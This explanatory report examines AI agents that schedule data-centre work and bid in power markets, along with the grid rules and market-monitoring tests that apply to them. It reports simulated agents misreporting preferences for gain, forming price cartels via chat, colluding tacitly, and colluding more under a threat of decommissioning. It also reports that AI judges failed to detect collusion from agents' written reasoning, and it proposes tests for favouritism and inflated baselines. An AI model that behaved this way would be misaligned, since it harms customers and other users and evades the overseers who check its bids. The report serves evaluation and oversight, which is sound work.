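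On two days when local demand peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25 percent for three hours. It did this by lowering the GPUs' power limits, pausing jobs or giving them fewer GPUs. Across 33 experiments and 212 jobs, it met every power target without slowing any job by more than its label allowed. But the researchers had chosen the jobs and measured each one's power use beforehand, which a data centre with outside customers couldn't do.

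A trial in London removed part of that advantage. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran the software for five days on 96 newer GPUs without telling it which jobs would arrive or when they would finish. The grid company National Grid and a research institute sent 22 requests containing more than 200 power targets, some without warning, and the cluster met all of them. In one simulated emergency, it cut its power use by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* confirms the result and dates the trial to December 2025.

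Williams and colleagues also moved work between two 80-GPU clusters, one in Virginia and one in Illinois. When they restricted power in Virginia for three hours, about 10 percent of the requests moved to Illinois, and the average wait for the first word of an answer in Virginia rose by about 30 milliseconds. A benchmarking tool generated these requests, although the paper's summary calls them live traffic.

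These are good results for the method, but most of the researchers work for Emerald AI, which sells the software. The London cluster also drew only 130 kilowatts, less than 0.2 percent of the 75-megawatt threshold for the main Texas rules on large electricity users.

### Texas rules on cutting load

The Texas law mentioned in the previous section, *S.B. No. 6* (Texas Legislature, June 2025), requires that utilities be able to cut off most large sites connected after 2025 when a power shortage is so severe that customers have to lose supply. It also creates a paid service in which customers of at least 75 megawatts reduce their use in an emergency after a day's notice. The service excludes any customer that already cuts its use when wholesale prices rise. An agent that reschedules jobs to save money could therefore disqualify its site from the service, perhaps without anyone having considered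 the trade-off.

Sites that share a grid connection with an existing generator face stricter conditions. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026) describes a July 2026 order on a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre beside a wind farm. In an emergency, the data centre must stop drawing power from the grid within 30 minutes, without compensation, and it can't join paid demand-response programmes. The developer argued that these shutdowns could damage servers and cause data loss. The regulators treated that risk as a trade-off for a faster connection.

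*Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Texas adopted its wider connection rules in September. Another route lets large customers connect if they accept cuts to their power when local lines are full, according to *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (The Energy Mag, 2026).

### Giving the scheduler a stake

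Emerald's software had no jobs of its own in these trials and took each job's priority from labels that people had set. *Springdrift* (2026), by contrast, describes an agent that can create, change and manage its own recurring jobs. By default, it skips its scheduled jobs after 20 unprompted work cycles or 500,000 tokens in an hour. Those limits don't determine whose work should go first on a shared machine.

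People are also starting to use language models to schedule whole clusters, mostly in research. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes systems that estimate how long jobs will take, cancel poor placements or choose hardware. Five related systems score proposed improvements in simulators or test software. Of these, only Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is reported to have been used in production.

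An agent that schedules its own jobs can gain by scheduling badly. No published case appears to show an agent in a working data centre favouring its own jobs, mislabelling them, crowding into a cheap hour with other agents or inflating a baseline. The claim that a scheduling agent would do these things is an inference from related behaviour observed in simulations and from two paper mills that inflated their baselines without any AI.

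### Favouring its own jobs

When two jobs want the same hour, the scheduler needs to know what a delay would cost. The full problem is to minimise

Σ pₜeₜ + Σ wⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the delay to job j in hours and wⱼ is the cost to the principal of each hour's delay. An agent favours its own jobs if it gives them a higher w than its principal would.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated three agents competing for GPU time, with an option to pay for priority. One agent noticed that eight standard-price hours remained and that two agents needed four each. It planned to share them with one rival because this "leaves no cheap hours for Agent B." The experiment had set the agents up as competitors, so this is weaker evidence about an agent that works for the same company as the people waiting.

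*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a more neutral set-up. Agents share a cluster with two GPUs, and any job unfinished when the reservation ends is lost. In one example, an agent's six 18-minute jobs occupy both GPUs for the whole period. If each job uses one GPU, they need 54 minutes, almost exactly the time left, so another agent can run nothing unless the first gives up some GPU time. The instructions don't mention sharing, competing or protecting one's own work, so this tests propensity.

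For a larger cluster, an evaluator could run a real list of jobs through an independent scheduler and compare its schedule with the agent's. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling* (2025) used a similar method to measure performance. It gave a language-model scheduler 100 jobs from the Polaris supercomputer, with users' names replaced by numbers, and compared its schedule with those of standard methods. To test for favouritism, the evaluator would tell the agent that some of the jobs were its own and hide this from the independent scheduler.

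Suppose 20 of the 100 jobs belong to the agent. Compared with the replay, they start 12 minutes earlier on average, and the other 80 start three minutes later. The average wait across all 100 jobs is the same, so the usual performance figures would not reveal the shift. The evaluator can then rerun the test with the ownership labels swapped. If the jobs newly labeled as the agent's now start earlier, ownership caused the advantage, but if the original 20 still do, the agent probably had another reason to favor them, such as their size.

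### Calling a job urgent

An agent that doesn't control the scheduler can still influence it by reporting a false w. In the Phoenix trial, this would have delayed other users and weakened the cluster's response to the grid. One of the trial's job mixes ran on 32 servers, 14 of them answering users in real time under a Flex 0 label. If every server counts equally, the labels on the remaining jobs allowed the cluster's total output to fall by 25 percent. Relabelling only the largest training job, on eight servers, from Flex 3 to Flex 0 would have halved the allowed reduction to 12.5 percent.

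Experiments on other allocation problems suggest that agents misreport when they can gain from it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had language-model agents rank the partners they wanted. The agents mostly told the truth under rules that didn't reward lying. Under the Boston mechanism, where a false ranking can win a better match, some lied and gained at others' expense. Under a more complicated rule, lying often backfired. The agents had no computing jobs to run, so applying these results to job queues is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

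The matching experiment also suggests how to test for mislabelling. The evaluator writes a set of jobs with known deadlines, hides their true priorities from the scheduler, and lets the agent label them. In half of the runs the labels affect the queue, and in the other half the agent knows they don't. An agent that exaggerates priorities equally in both halves has probably misunderstood the labels, but one that exaggerates only when the labels affect the queue is responding to the incentive.

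In ordinary use, the company can check a sample of labels afterwards. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a scoring system along these lines for agents that overstate their confidence to gain influence. It checks only some outcomes and makes agents bear the cost that their reports impose on others. If a false label gains an agent G hours in the queue and the company audits a fraction a of labels, the penalty F has to satisfy

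a × F > G

If one label in 20 is audited, deterring a false label that gains ten hours takes a penalty of more than 200 hours. Even that might not deter an agent that optimizes only for its current job, so the company may have to take away the agent's right to set labels.

### Many agents in the same cheap hour

Rescheduling can also fail when every agent is honest. Suppose 100 sites face the four-hour problem above, and every extra megawatt of demand in an hour raises that hour's price by 10 cents per MWh. If they all follow the $350 plan, together they add 500 megawatts of demand to each of the two cheapest hours.

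| Hour | Forecast price | Price after all 100 sites respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 | $90 |
| 2 | $40 | $90 |
| 3 | $30 | $80 |
| 4 | $70 | $70 |

Each site pays $850. If all of them had spread their work evenly, each would have paid $825. The cheapest joint plan would use all four hours and cost each site about $768. The fourth hour is now the cheapest, so agents that learn from today's prices may all move there tomorrow.

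*The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) simulated 11 groups of data centres with the capacity expected in 2030. When they ignored electricity prices, their combined demand stayed between about 6.1 and 7.2 gigawatts. When they followed prices, it peaked at 9.2 gigawatts in summer and 9.3 in winter, about 30 percent higher. The largest hour-to-hour change in demand at a single site grew from 0.19 to 1.6 gigawatts.

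This can happen even if the sites don't communicate. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) points out that more and more firms sell forecasts of when demand will peak, and that large users could end up acting together if many rely on the same forecasts. Agents may add another cause. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language models that repeatedly chose whether to use a limited resource produced sudden peaks in demand. The paper attributes these peaks to shared habits of reasoning and to patterns the models saw in a few rounds of noise.

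A little similarity goes a long way. If 100 agents each request a resource with a probability of one half, and they decide independently, the number of requests has a standard deviation of 5, so it will usually be between 40 and 60. In general, the variance is

N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of agents, p is the chance that each makes a request, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 16.5, and demand will often exceed 70 or fall below 30.

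To measure that correlation, an evaluator has to test many agents at once rather than one agent repeatedly, with the price responding to their combined demand. The test should vary how many agents use the same model and the same forecast, and record the peak and the largest hourly change in combined demand. Random delays would be a simple remedy to try, since they would put little burden on each site.

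Grid operators have already seen large groups of data centres change their demand together. Mughees and colleagues report that a power-line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 led data centres to move about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to backup systems. A fault in July 2026 disconnected more than 3 gigawatts. Protective equipment caused both drops in demand, not agents looking for cheap power. The events are evidence of how a sudden shared response can affect a grid, but not that agents would produce one. Texas regulators have approved a rule that requires data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

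### Payment for cuts that never happened

In demand response, a customer earns money by using less electricity when the grid asks. Nobody can meter electricity that a customer didn't use, so the programme needs a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would have used otherwise:

payment = price × (baseline − metered use)

Under ISO New England's rules in 2007, a customer's first baseline was its average electricity use between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five working days. The baseline was then updated to reflect recent use, excluding every day when the grid operator accepted the customer's offer to cut use. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline almost indefinitely.

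Suppose an agent runs a data centre that normally uses 20 megawatts during the day. In the baseline week, it moves 4 megawatts of night work into the day, then moves it back.

| | Baseline | Metered use | Cut paid for | Real cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest site that pauses 4 MW of jobs | 20 MW | 16 MW | 4 MW | 4 MW |
| Site with an inflated baseline | 24 MW | 20 MW | 4 MW | 0 MW |

At $70 per MWh, the second site earns $3,080 a day for 11 hours of cuts that it never makes, or about $370,000 over 120 working days. If night power costs $40 per MWh, moving the work for a week costs $6,600, which the site earns back on the third day. A factory that tried this would have to waste electricity or buy more than usual, but a data centre can do useful work with the extra power, so its scheme would be cheaper and harder to spot.

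Two paper mills in Maine did much the same. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, whose mill used about 20 megawatts, turned down its generator by 3 megawatts during the baseline hours and bought about $10,000 of replacement power from the grid. It then returned the generator to normal and offered cuts almost every working day at the minimum price of $50, which kept the baseline high. Lincoln received $379,016 over about six months for cuts that FERC concluded never occurred.

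In a larger scheme, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), Rumford Paper Company turned down its mill's generator by 30 to 40 megawatts in the baseline week, at a cost of $120,000. New England's electricity customers then paid $3.34 million for cuts the mill didn't make, of which Rumford received $2.84 million. Its managers had repeatedly asked the consultant who proposed the plan whether it was legitimate, and he assured them it was.

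ISO New England's market monitor reported both mills, and FERC opened its investigations in March 2008. Rumford settled in 2013 and Lincoln in 2016, both admitting the facts without admitting or denying fraud. FERC set penalties of $10 million for Rumford and $5 million for Lincoln, but both companies were in bankruptcy. Rumford's settlement was only $200,000 more than it had received, and FERC considered Lincoln unlikely to pay in full. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) adds that FERC assessed penalties of $7.5 million against the consulting firm and $1.25 million against the consultant himself.

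These cases show that the incentive exists and that people have acted on it. An agent told to minimise the site's net electricity cost could find the same plan by trying different schedules, without being told to deceive anyone. It might not represent the plan as deception, which matters because FERC's rule against manipulation applies only to a party with a guilty state of mind. The agent's logs could be the best evidence of what the agent or the person who instructed it was trying to do.

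To test for an inflated baseline, an evaluator compares the electricity meter readings with the job logs. They first compare the baseline week with the weeks before the site joined the programme. A jump in daytime work that ends with the baseline week is suspicious, but an honest site may have had a deadline. The evaluator should then look for jobs that the site paused, slowed or relocated to make each paid cut. A real cut of 4 megawatts for 11 hours would delay or slow about 4,300 server-hours of work on the eight-GPU machines described earlier. If the logs show no such jobs, and the site has no battery or generator, the cut probably didn't happen.

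In London, researchers checked the GPUs' own power readings against separate meters on the racks. A grid operator could ask for the same check before it pays, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit either set of readings.

Changing the payment rules can also remove the incentive. In February 2008, ISO New England raised the minimum offer from $50 to $121 so that fewer offers would succeed and more ordinary days would count towards the baseline. It accepted no offer from Lincoln after 7 February. Under the Texas order, the data centre beside the wind farm receives nothing for a cut, so it has no reason to exaggerate one.

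## Can market surveillance catch a bidding agent that manipulates prices?

A bidding agent could raise the price that everybody pays, and in simulated markets agents have done this without being told to. Market monitors, which watch bids and prices in wholesale power markets, have good tools for stopping one generator from charging far more than its costs. Their tools are much weaker against large buyers, and against several agents that keep prices moderately high without any agreement.

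### Sellers that could send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit over 30 rounds. In most sessions the sellers could message one another between rounds, but the researchers did not suggest that they fix prices.

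| GPT-4.1 sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| With messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| With messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| With messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

The average price was $2.81 higher when sellers could message each other, which put it just above the competitive level. This is weak evidence that messages affect prices, because each condition had only ten sessions and the margins of error overlap. An AI judge that read the sellers' private plans found more coordination when they could talk. Sellers who could talk earned less because buyers refused many of their prices. At these averages, sellers sold roughly 43 lots with messages and 79 without.

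Pressure had a larger effect. When a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission any agent with poor profit margins, the price rose to $96.26. An overseer agent that read the messages and could restrict them lowered the price when there was no such note, but had almost no effect when there was one. A principal could easily write a similar instruction without thinking of it as an invitation to collude.

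The choice of model had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, prices averaged $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a web-forum post, reports a harsher result. Three buyers and three sellers were told to maximise profit and traded for eight rounds, with the option to use a chat channel. Some sellers used the channel to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then scored each game's log out of ten for illegality. The table gives the share of games that scored seven or more.

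| Model | Share | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 75% | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71% | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| o4-mini | 62% | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 57% | DeepSeek V3 | 26% |
| o3 | 51% | GPT-4o | 23% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 47% | Grok 3 Beta | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | | |

These rates are rough because the post doesn't give the number of games per model, and o3 judged all the games, including its own. The instructions also told the agents that risk checks were another system's job, which may have encouraged them to ignore the law. Even so, every model formed cartels in some games. Banning chat between sellers would not have fully stopped this, because some agents arranged prices with a buyer instead.

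An investigator who found such messages would have an easy case. But a power auction doesn't give bidders a chat channel, so experiments in which agents see only prices and their own results are more relevant.

### The collusion index

Economists use the term tacit collusion when competitors keep prices high without an agreement. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found it among simple learning programs. By 2024, researchers had also found it among language models that set prices and among models that chose how much to produce, a set-up known as Cournot competition. Most newer tests use price-setting and measure the result with an index from the 2020 study:

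index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under competition, and an index of 1 means they earn as much as if one company owned them all.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that two agents running a small DeepSeek model each made an average profit of 27.36 over 300 rounds, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index was therefore (27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.44.

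The index can fall while customers pay more. When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the index dropped to 0.19, but the average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. The agents had set their prices so high that they lost sales, which left both them and their customers worse off. An evaluator should therefore report prices alongside the index. The instruction worked better on GPT-5.4, a newer model.

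In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) calculated the index for nine models in two-firm markets and for eight of those models in three-firm markets. The table gives six of their results.

| Model | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
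| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

A negative index means the firms earned less than they would have under competition. For the three commercial models, adding a third firm cut the index by half or more. That is encouraging for large markets, but a power line at capacity can leave a town with only two or three possible suppliers. The results also varied widely between runs, and each model had only six runs with three firms.

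*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient agents raised prices by 57 percent when they ran on a recent closed model and by 22 percent when they ran on DeepSeek-R1, while short-sighted agents brought prices down. Mixing large and small models sometimes strengthened collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Requiring rivals to use different models would therefore not reliably prevent collusion.

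Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a company sets up its agent matters as much as the model. Their two sellers offered identical goods, and the cheaper one won every customer. Agents that saw the full history of their rival's prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that received only a summary, and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other. A regulator who approved a model after testing it in one set-up would know little about its behaviour in the other.

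Ordinary learning programs did better in the same market, with 25 of 28 pairings ending near the competitive price. But markets with only programs that learn from their own profits typically took about 600,000 rounds to get there. In a power market that settles every five minutes, that many rounds would take almost six years.

### Tests on power markets

In the local electricity market that Lotfi and colleagues simulated, the price rose well above the theoretical equilibrium even though the language models representing households couldn't exchange messages. The models' instructions included the utility's retail price, so sellers could infer that buyers would accept anything lower. Each sale gave sellers a reason to ask for slightly more, and the price was still rising when the simulation ended. A simpler learning program also finished above the equilibrium, at about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour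 compared with the language models' 18.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou studied a wholesale market with four generators on a small grid. Each generator's agent learned by trial and error over 100,000 auctions, seeing only its own results and the price at every location. The researchers ran 18 versions with different demand, costs and grid limits. Prices were modestly above the competitive level when power lines had ample spare capacity and far above it when the lines were at capacity.

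High prices alone don't establish collusion, because a generator behind a full power line can charge more without any help from its rivals. The researchers therefore chose three suspicious cases and tested each in three ways:

- They forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. If the others cut their bids, hurt the defector and later returned to high bids, they were punishing it.
- They retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit, then repeated the forced defection. If the punishment disappeared, it had depended on the agents' dealings over time.
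- They let the generators take turns choosing the most profitable bid. If the defectors' profits rose at first and then fell below their original level, the agents had been passing up a quick gain that would have cost them later.

Two cases passed all three tests and the third passed none, although its prices were also high. Even in the first two, bids stayed high after the retraining, so ordinary market power accounted for part of the increase.

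This is the best available evidence that tacit collusion could arise in a power auction, but demand and costs stayed fixed in each version, which makes it easier for agents to settle into a pattern. The agents were also reinforcement learning systems trained for bidding, not language models. A monitor couldn't run these tests in a live market because it has no right to take over a company's bids, but it could run them in a simulator if the company provided a copy of the agent.

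### What market monitors check

PJM's market monitor is a company independent of the grid operator's management and of market participants, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). The monitor analyses the market, and the federal regulator, FERC, can enforce the rules. New England's monitor is part of the grid operator, but it sent its *2025 Annual Markets Report* (ISO New England, 2026) to FERC and the operator at the same time, as FERC requires.

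The market monitors for PJM and New England both judged last year's energy markets competitive. MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not* reports that the PJM monitor judged capacity auctions, which pay companies to have power plants available in later years, not competitive. In New England, wholesale costs rose 48 percent in 2025, to $15 billion. ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE market monitor issues 2025 report* attributes the rise to higher natural gas prices, tighter supply and changes in power plants and market rules. A monitor that treated every large increase as manipulation would be wrong most of the time, so it needs narrower tests.

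The pivotal-supplier test identifies companies that could name their price. A supplier is pivotal if the market can't meet demand without it, which is the case when this ratio falls below 1:

residual supply index = (total supply − the supplier's own supply) / demand

In the earlier auction example, a wind farm, a gas plant and a reserve plant each offer 60 MWh, and households need 100 MWh. Removing any one plant leaves 120 MWh, so the index is 1.2 and no plant is pivotal. If a data centre also buys 40 MWh whatever the price, the index falls to 0.86 and all three plants become pivotal. An agent that only buys electricity can therefore give sellers market power.

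The test measures the opportunity to raise prices, not whether anyone has done so. PJM applies a version that removes three suppliers together, which also helps identify groups that could profit from coordinating.

### A conduct-and-impact example

New York's grid operator, NYISO, checks bids in two steps, set out in its *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*. Each generator has a reference level, an estimate of what it would bid under competition. NYISO prefers to base this on the generator's accepted bids in competitive periods over the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. It can also use past market prices or cost data from the company.

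Outside areas where power lines are full, a bid fails the conduct test if it exceeds the reference level by more than 300 percent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower. For the impact test, NYISO then calculates what the market price would have been without the high bid. If the bid raised the price by 200 percent or $100 per MWh, whichever is lower, NYISO can replace the bid with the reference level.

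Suppose the reserve plant is under repair and the gas plant has a reference level of $40. Households need 100 MWh, so they use all 60 MWh of wind power and 40 MWh from the gas plant, whose agent can set the price. The conduct limit is $140, which is the reference level plus $100, because $100 is less than 300 percent of $40. The impact limit is a price increase of $80.

| Gas plant's bid | Conduct test | Price increase | Result | Households pay |
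|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Passes | $0 | Bid stands | $4,000 |
| $75 | Passes | $35 | Bid stands | $7,500 |
| $115 | Passes | $75 | NYISO may need FERC's permission to act | $11,500 |
| $170 | Fails | $130, fails | NYISO replaces the bid with $40 | $4,000 |

At $115, the bid passes the conduct test but nearly triples the price. When a bid like this departs significantly from competitive conduct and raises the price by more than 100 percent, NYISO has to ask FERC for permission to intervene, unless the company has a legitimate explanation. The $75 bid triggers neither procedure, although it costs households an extra $3,500 an hour. An agent that learned from which bids NYISO replaced could settle on bids like the $75 one without knowing the limits existed.

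Limits are usually tighter where power lines are full. In those areas, NYISO's market software runs both tests automatically, so the method is fast enough for agents that revise their bids every few minutes. Elsewhere, NYISO normally asks the company for an explanation first. NYISO also won't apply an automatic correction that would raise the area's average day-ahead price over the whole day.

A gradual increase is harder to catch. An agent that raised its bids a little each month could raise its own reference level, much as the paper mills raised their baselines. NYISO can exclude bids that would push the reference level well away from a generator's true costs, but it needs good cost data to do so. A gas plant's costs are fairly clear, but much of a battery's cost of selling now is the lost chance to sell at a better price later, so its reference level depends on a forecast.

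### Losses in one place and gains in another

Now suppose the reserve plant is running again at $120 per MWh and the data centre has bought its 40 MWh. The market price is already $120. If the gas plant bids $170, it sells only 20 MWh instead of 60 and the price rises to $170. The bid fails the conduct test, but it passes the impact test because the $50 price increase is below the $100 limit that applies at this price.

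The gas plant's bid cuts its own profit from $4,800 to $2,600, but the higher price earns the wind farm an extra $3,000. If the same company owns both, it gains $800, even though the bid looks like a mistake when the gas plant is considered alone.

A trader might buy power at a loss to move a price that determines the value of a larger financial contract. Monitors look for this pattern with screens that compare a company's losses in one market with its gains elsewhere. NYISO has a related check for generators that run when the price is below 20 percent of their reference level and add to congestion on the lines. Monitors have difficulty seeing all of a company's positions, which may be spread across several grid operators and financial exchanges. An agent told to maximise the company's total profit could find such a trade by experiment, but two agents that each maximised the profit of a single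 plant would have less reason to make it.

In continuous markets, such as Europe's intraday exchanges, monitors also examine the order book, which records every offer to buy or sell and every change to those offers. A typical warning sign is a large order that moves the price and that the trader cancels just after trading on the other side. But battery software constantly changes its orders for legitimate reasons, such as a new weather forecast. Counting cancelled orders would flag most automated traders, so a monitor also has to check whether the cancellations repeatedly helped the trader's other orders.

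### What investigators have to prove

American law has banned manipulation in wholesale electricity markets since 2005. Under FERC's rule, investigators have to show that somebody intentionally or recklessly used a fraudulent scheme or deception in connection with a sale of electricity or transmission that FERC regulates. A high bid alone is not a violation. Price-fixing between rivals falls under antitrust law, which requires evidence of an agreement.

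A 2013 case against a power-trading subsidiary of the bank JP Morgan shows how investigators established deception. The subsidiary controlled power plants that were usually too expensive to run at market prices. FERC's investigators identified 12 bidding strategies, used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012, that led grid operators to make extra payments intended to cover generators' costs. The bids made little commercial sense without those payments. The investigators concluded that the company knew the grid operators got nothing extra for the money.

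The company agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations, so no court ruled on whether the evidence was sufficient.

The EU's regulation on energy market manipulation, known as REMIT, puts more weight on effects. Its definition of manipulation includes orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and orders that hold a price at an artificial level. A trader accused of the latter can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Attempted manipulation, however, requires intent.

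The 2024 revision of REMIT, which added the duties on algorithmic trading mentioned earlier, also lets regulators require a firm to describe its trading strategies and controls. A firm can do this easily for a program with fixed rules. A firm using a language model could supply the model's instructions and limits, but the experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that these may not show what the agent will do against a particular rival.

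### When the bidder is a model

If an agent had devised JP Morgan's strategies, investigators would have had trouble showing that anybody at the company meant to deceive the grid operators. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that a company's instructions may mention only profit, or even forbid collusion, and that the agent's written reasoning may contain no plan to keep prices high.

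An experiment in the paper supports the argument about reasoning. The researchers altered a model to vary its collusion index from 0.01 to 0.78, then had seven AI judges assess its written reasoning. The judges' scores did not reliably follow the change in behaviour.

Lee and Park found more mixed results. The Claude models described cooperative aims and priced accordingly, so an investigator could have found evidence of those aims in their logs. None of the open models used cooperative language, and most of them priced below the competitive level. A written plan to keep prices up is therefore useful evidence, but investigators shouldn't clear an agent just because they don't find one.

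Recklessness may be more practical to prove than intent. If a monitor warned a company that its agent was exploiting a payment rule, and the company left the agent running, investigators could focus on what the company did after the warning. This wouldn't help with the first weeks of trading, before any warning. It would also be weak against tacit collusion, where each company could say that its agent was responding to the market and that nobody had deceived anyone.

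The best reply to the problem of intent is that conduct-and-impact tests don't require proof of it. NYISO can replace the $170 bid whether it came from a greedy trader, a faulty forecast or an agent that had learned to cooperate with its rivals. Replacing the bid protects customers whether the cause is collusion or ordinary market power, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's difficulty in telling the two apart matters much less here.

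This reply is convincing for large increases by generators with known costs. It is much less convincing for smaller increases, such as the $75 bid, and correcting some bids won't deter an agent that keeps its profits from every bid that passes. Tighter limits would catch more of the smaller increases, but would also override bids from generators whose costs had really risen.

A monitor that tests bids one at a time can also miss the combined effect of several agents. Suppose the market needs 100 MWh and two gas plants can each supply 60 MWh. Both plants have reference levels of $40 but bid $150. Replacing one plant's bid with its reference level leaves the price at $150, because the market still needs 40 MWh from the other plant. Replacing both bids lowers the price to $40. A monitor should therefore test all the suspicious bids together.

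### Large buyers

Most of these tests are designed for bidders trying to raise the price, but a data centre's agent would try to lower it. In the earlier auction example, the agent did so by asking for less electricity. NYISO's limits on high bids would not apply, because they cover generators and storage. ISO New England's annual review does measure how concentrated buyers are, but its pivotal-supplier and withholding tests apply to sellers.

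A matching test for buyers would need to estimate how much electricity the data centre would have bought if it had ignored its effect on the price. Demand response has the same baseline problem, but it is harder here because computing work can move to another hour or another state for many innocent reasons. A monitor could ask for the job logs and check whether the site postponed work that was worth more than the electricity would have cost.

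The behaviour is also less clearly harmful. In the example, households save $3,000 when the data centre buys less, and the generators earn less. Demand response pays people to buy less when power is scarce. The case for intervention is stronger when the buyer also holds a financial contract that pays out when prices fall, or when it buys too little a day ahead and leaves the grid operator to find the rest at short notice.

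### Records and tests before an agent bids

A monitor can't study how agents bid if it doesn't know which bids they made. A bid normally identifies the company and the plant, which is enough to send a bill or a penalty, but it may not show whether a person, a fixed program or a language model chose the price. Fluence's objection to disclosing automatic rebids in Australia suggests that companies may resist providing this information. Fluence rightly notes that traders often trigger automatic rebids, so a yes-or-no label would hide much of the trader's role.

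A more useful record would include the version of the model, its instructions, the data it received, the bid it proposed and any change a person or checking program made to that bid. A monitor could then rerun the decision with a different rival price and see how the agent's bid changes.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further and proposes requiring agents to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. The tests would stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. The paper responds to objections that simulated markets are too simple, that people may legally follow a rival's price, and that certification would be a burden while models improve so quickly.

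The concern about simple simulations is serious. A certificate for a model alone would be of little use, because the results of Bichler and colleagues depended so much on the set-up, and an agent might behave differently if it recognised the test. But power markets are better suited to certification than most markets. Texas already tests the companies that submit bids on behalf of others, and a grid operator has the network model and past bids needed for a realistic simulation. The operator could require an agent to trade against copies of itself and against the other bidding systems in its area, then repeat the test whenever the company changed the model, the instructions or the data the agent sees.
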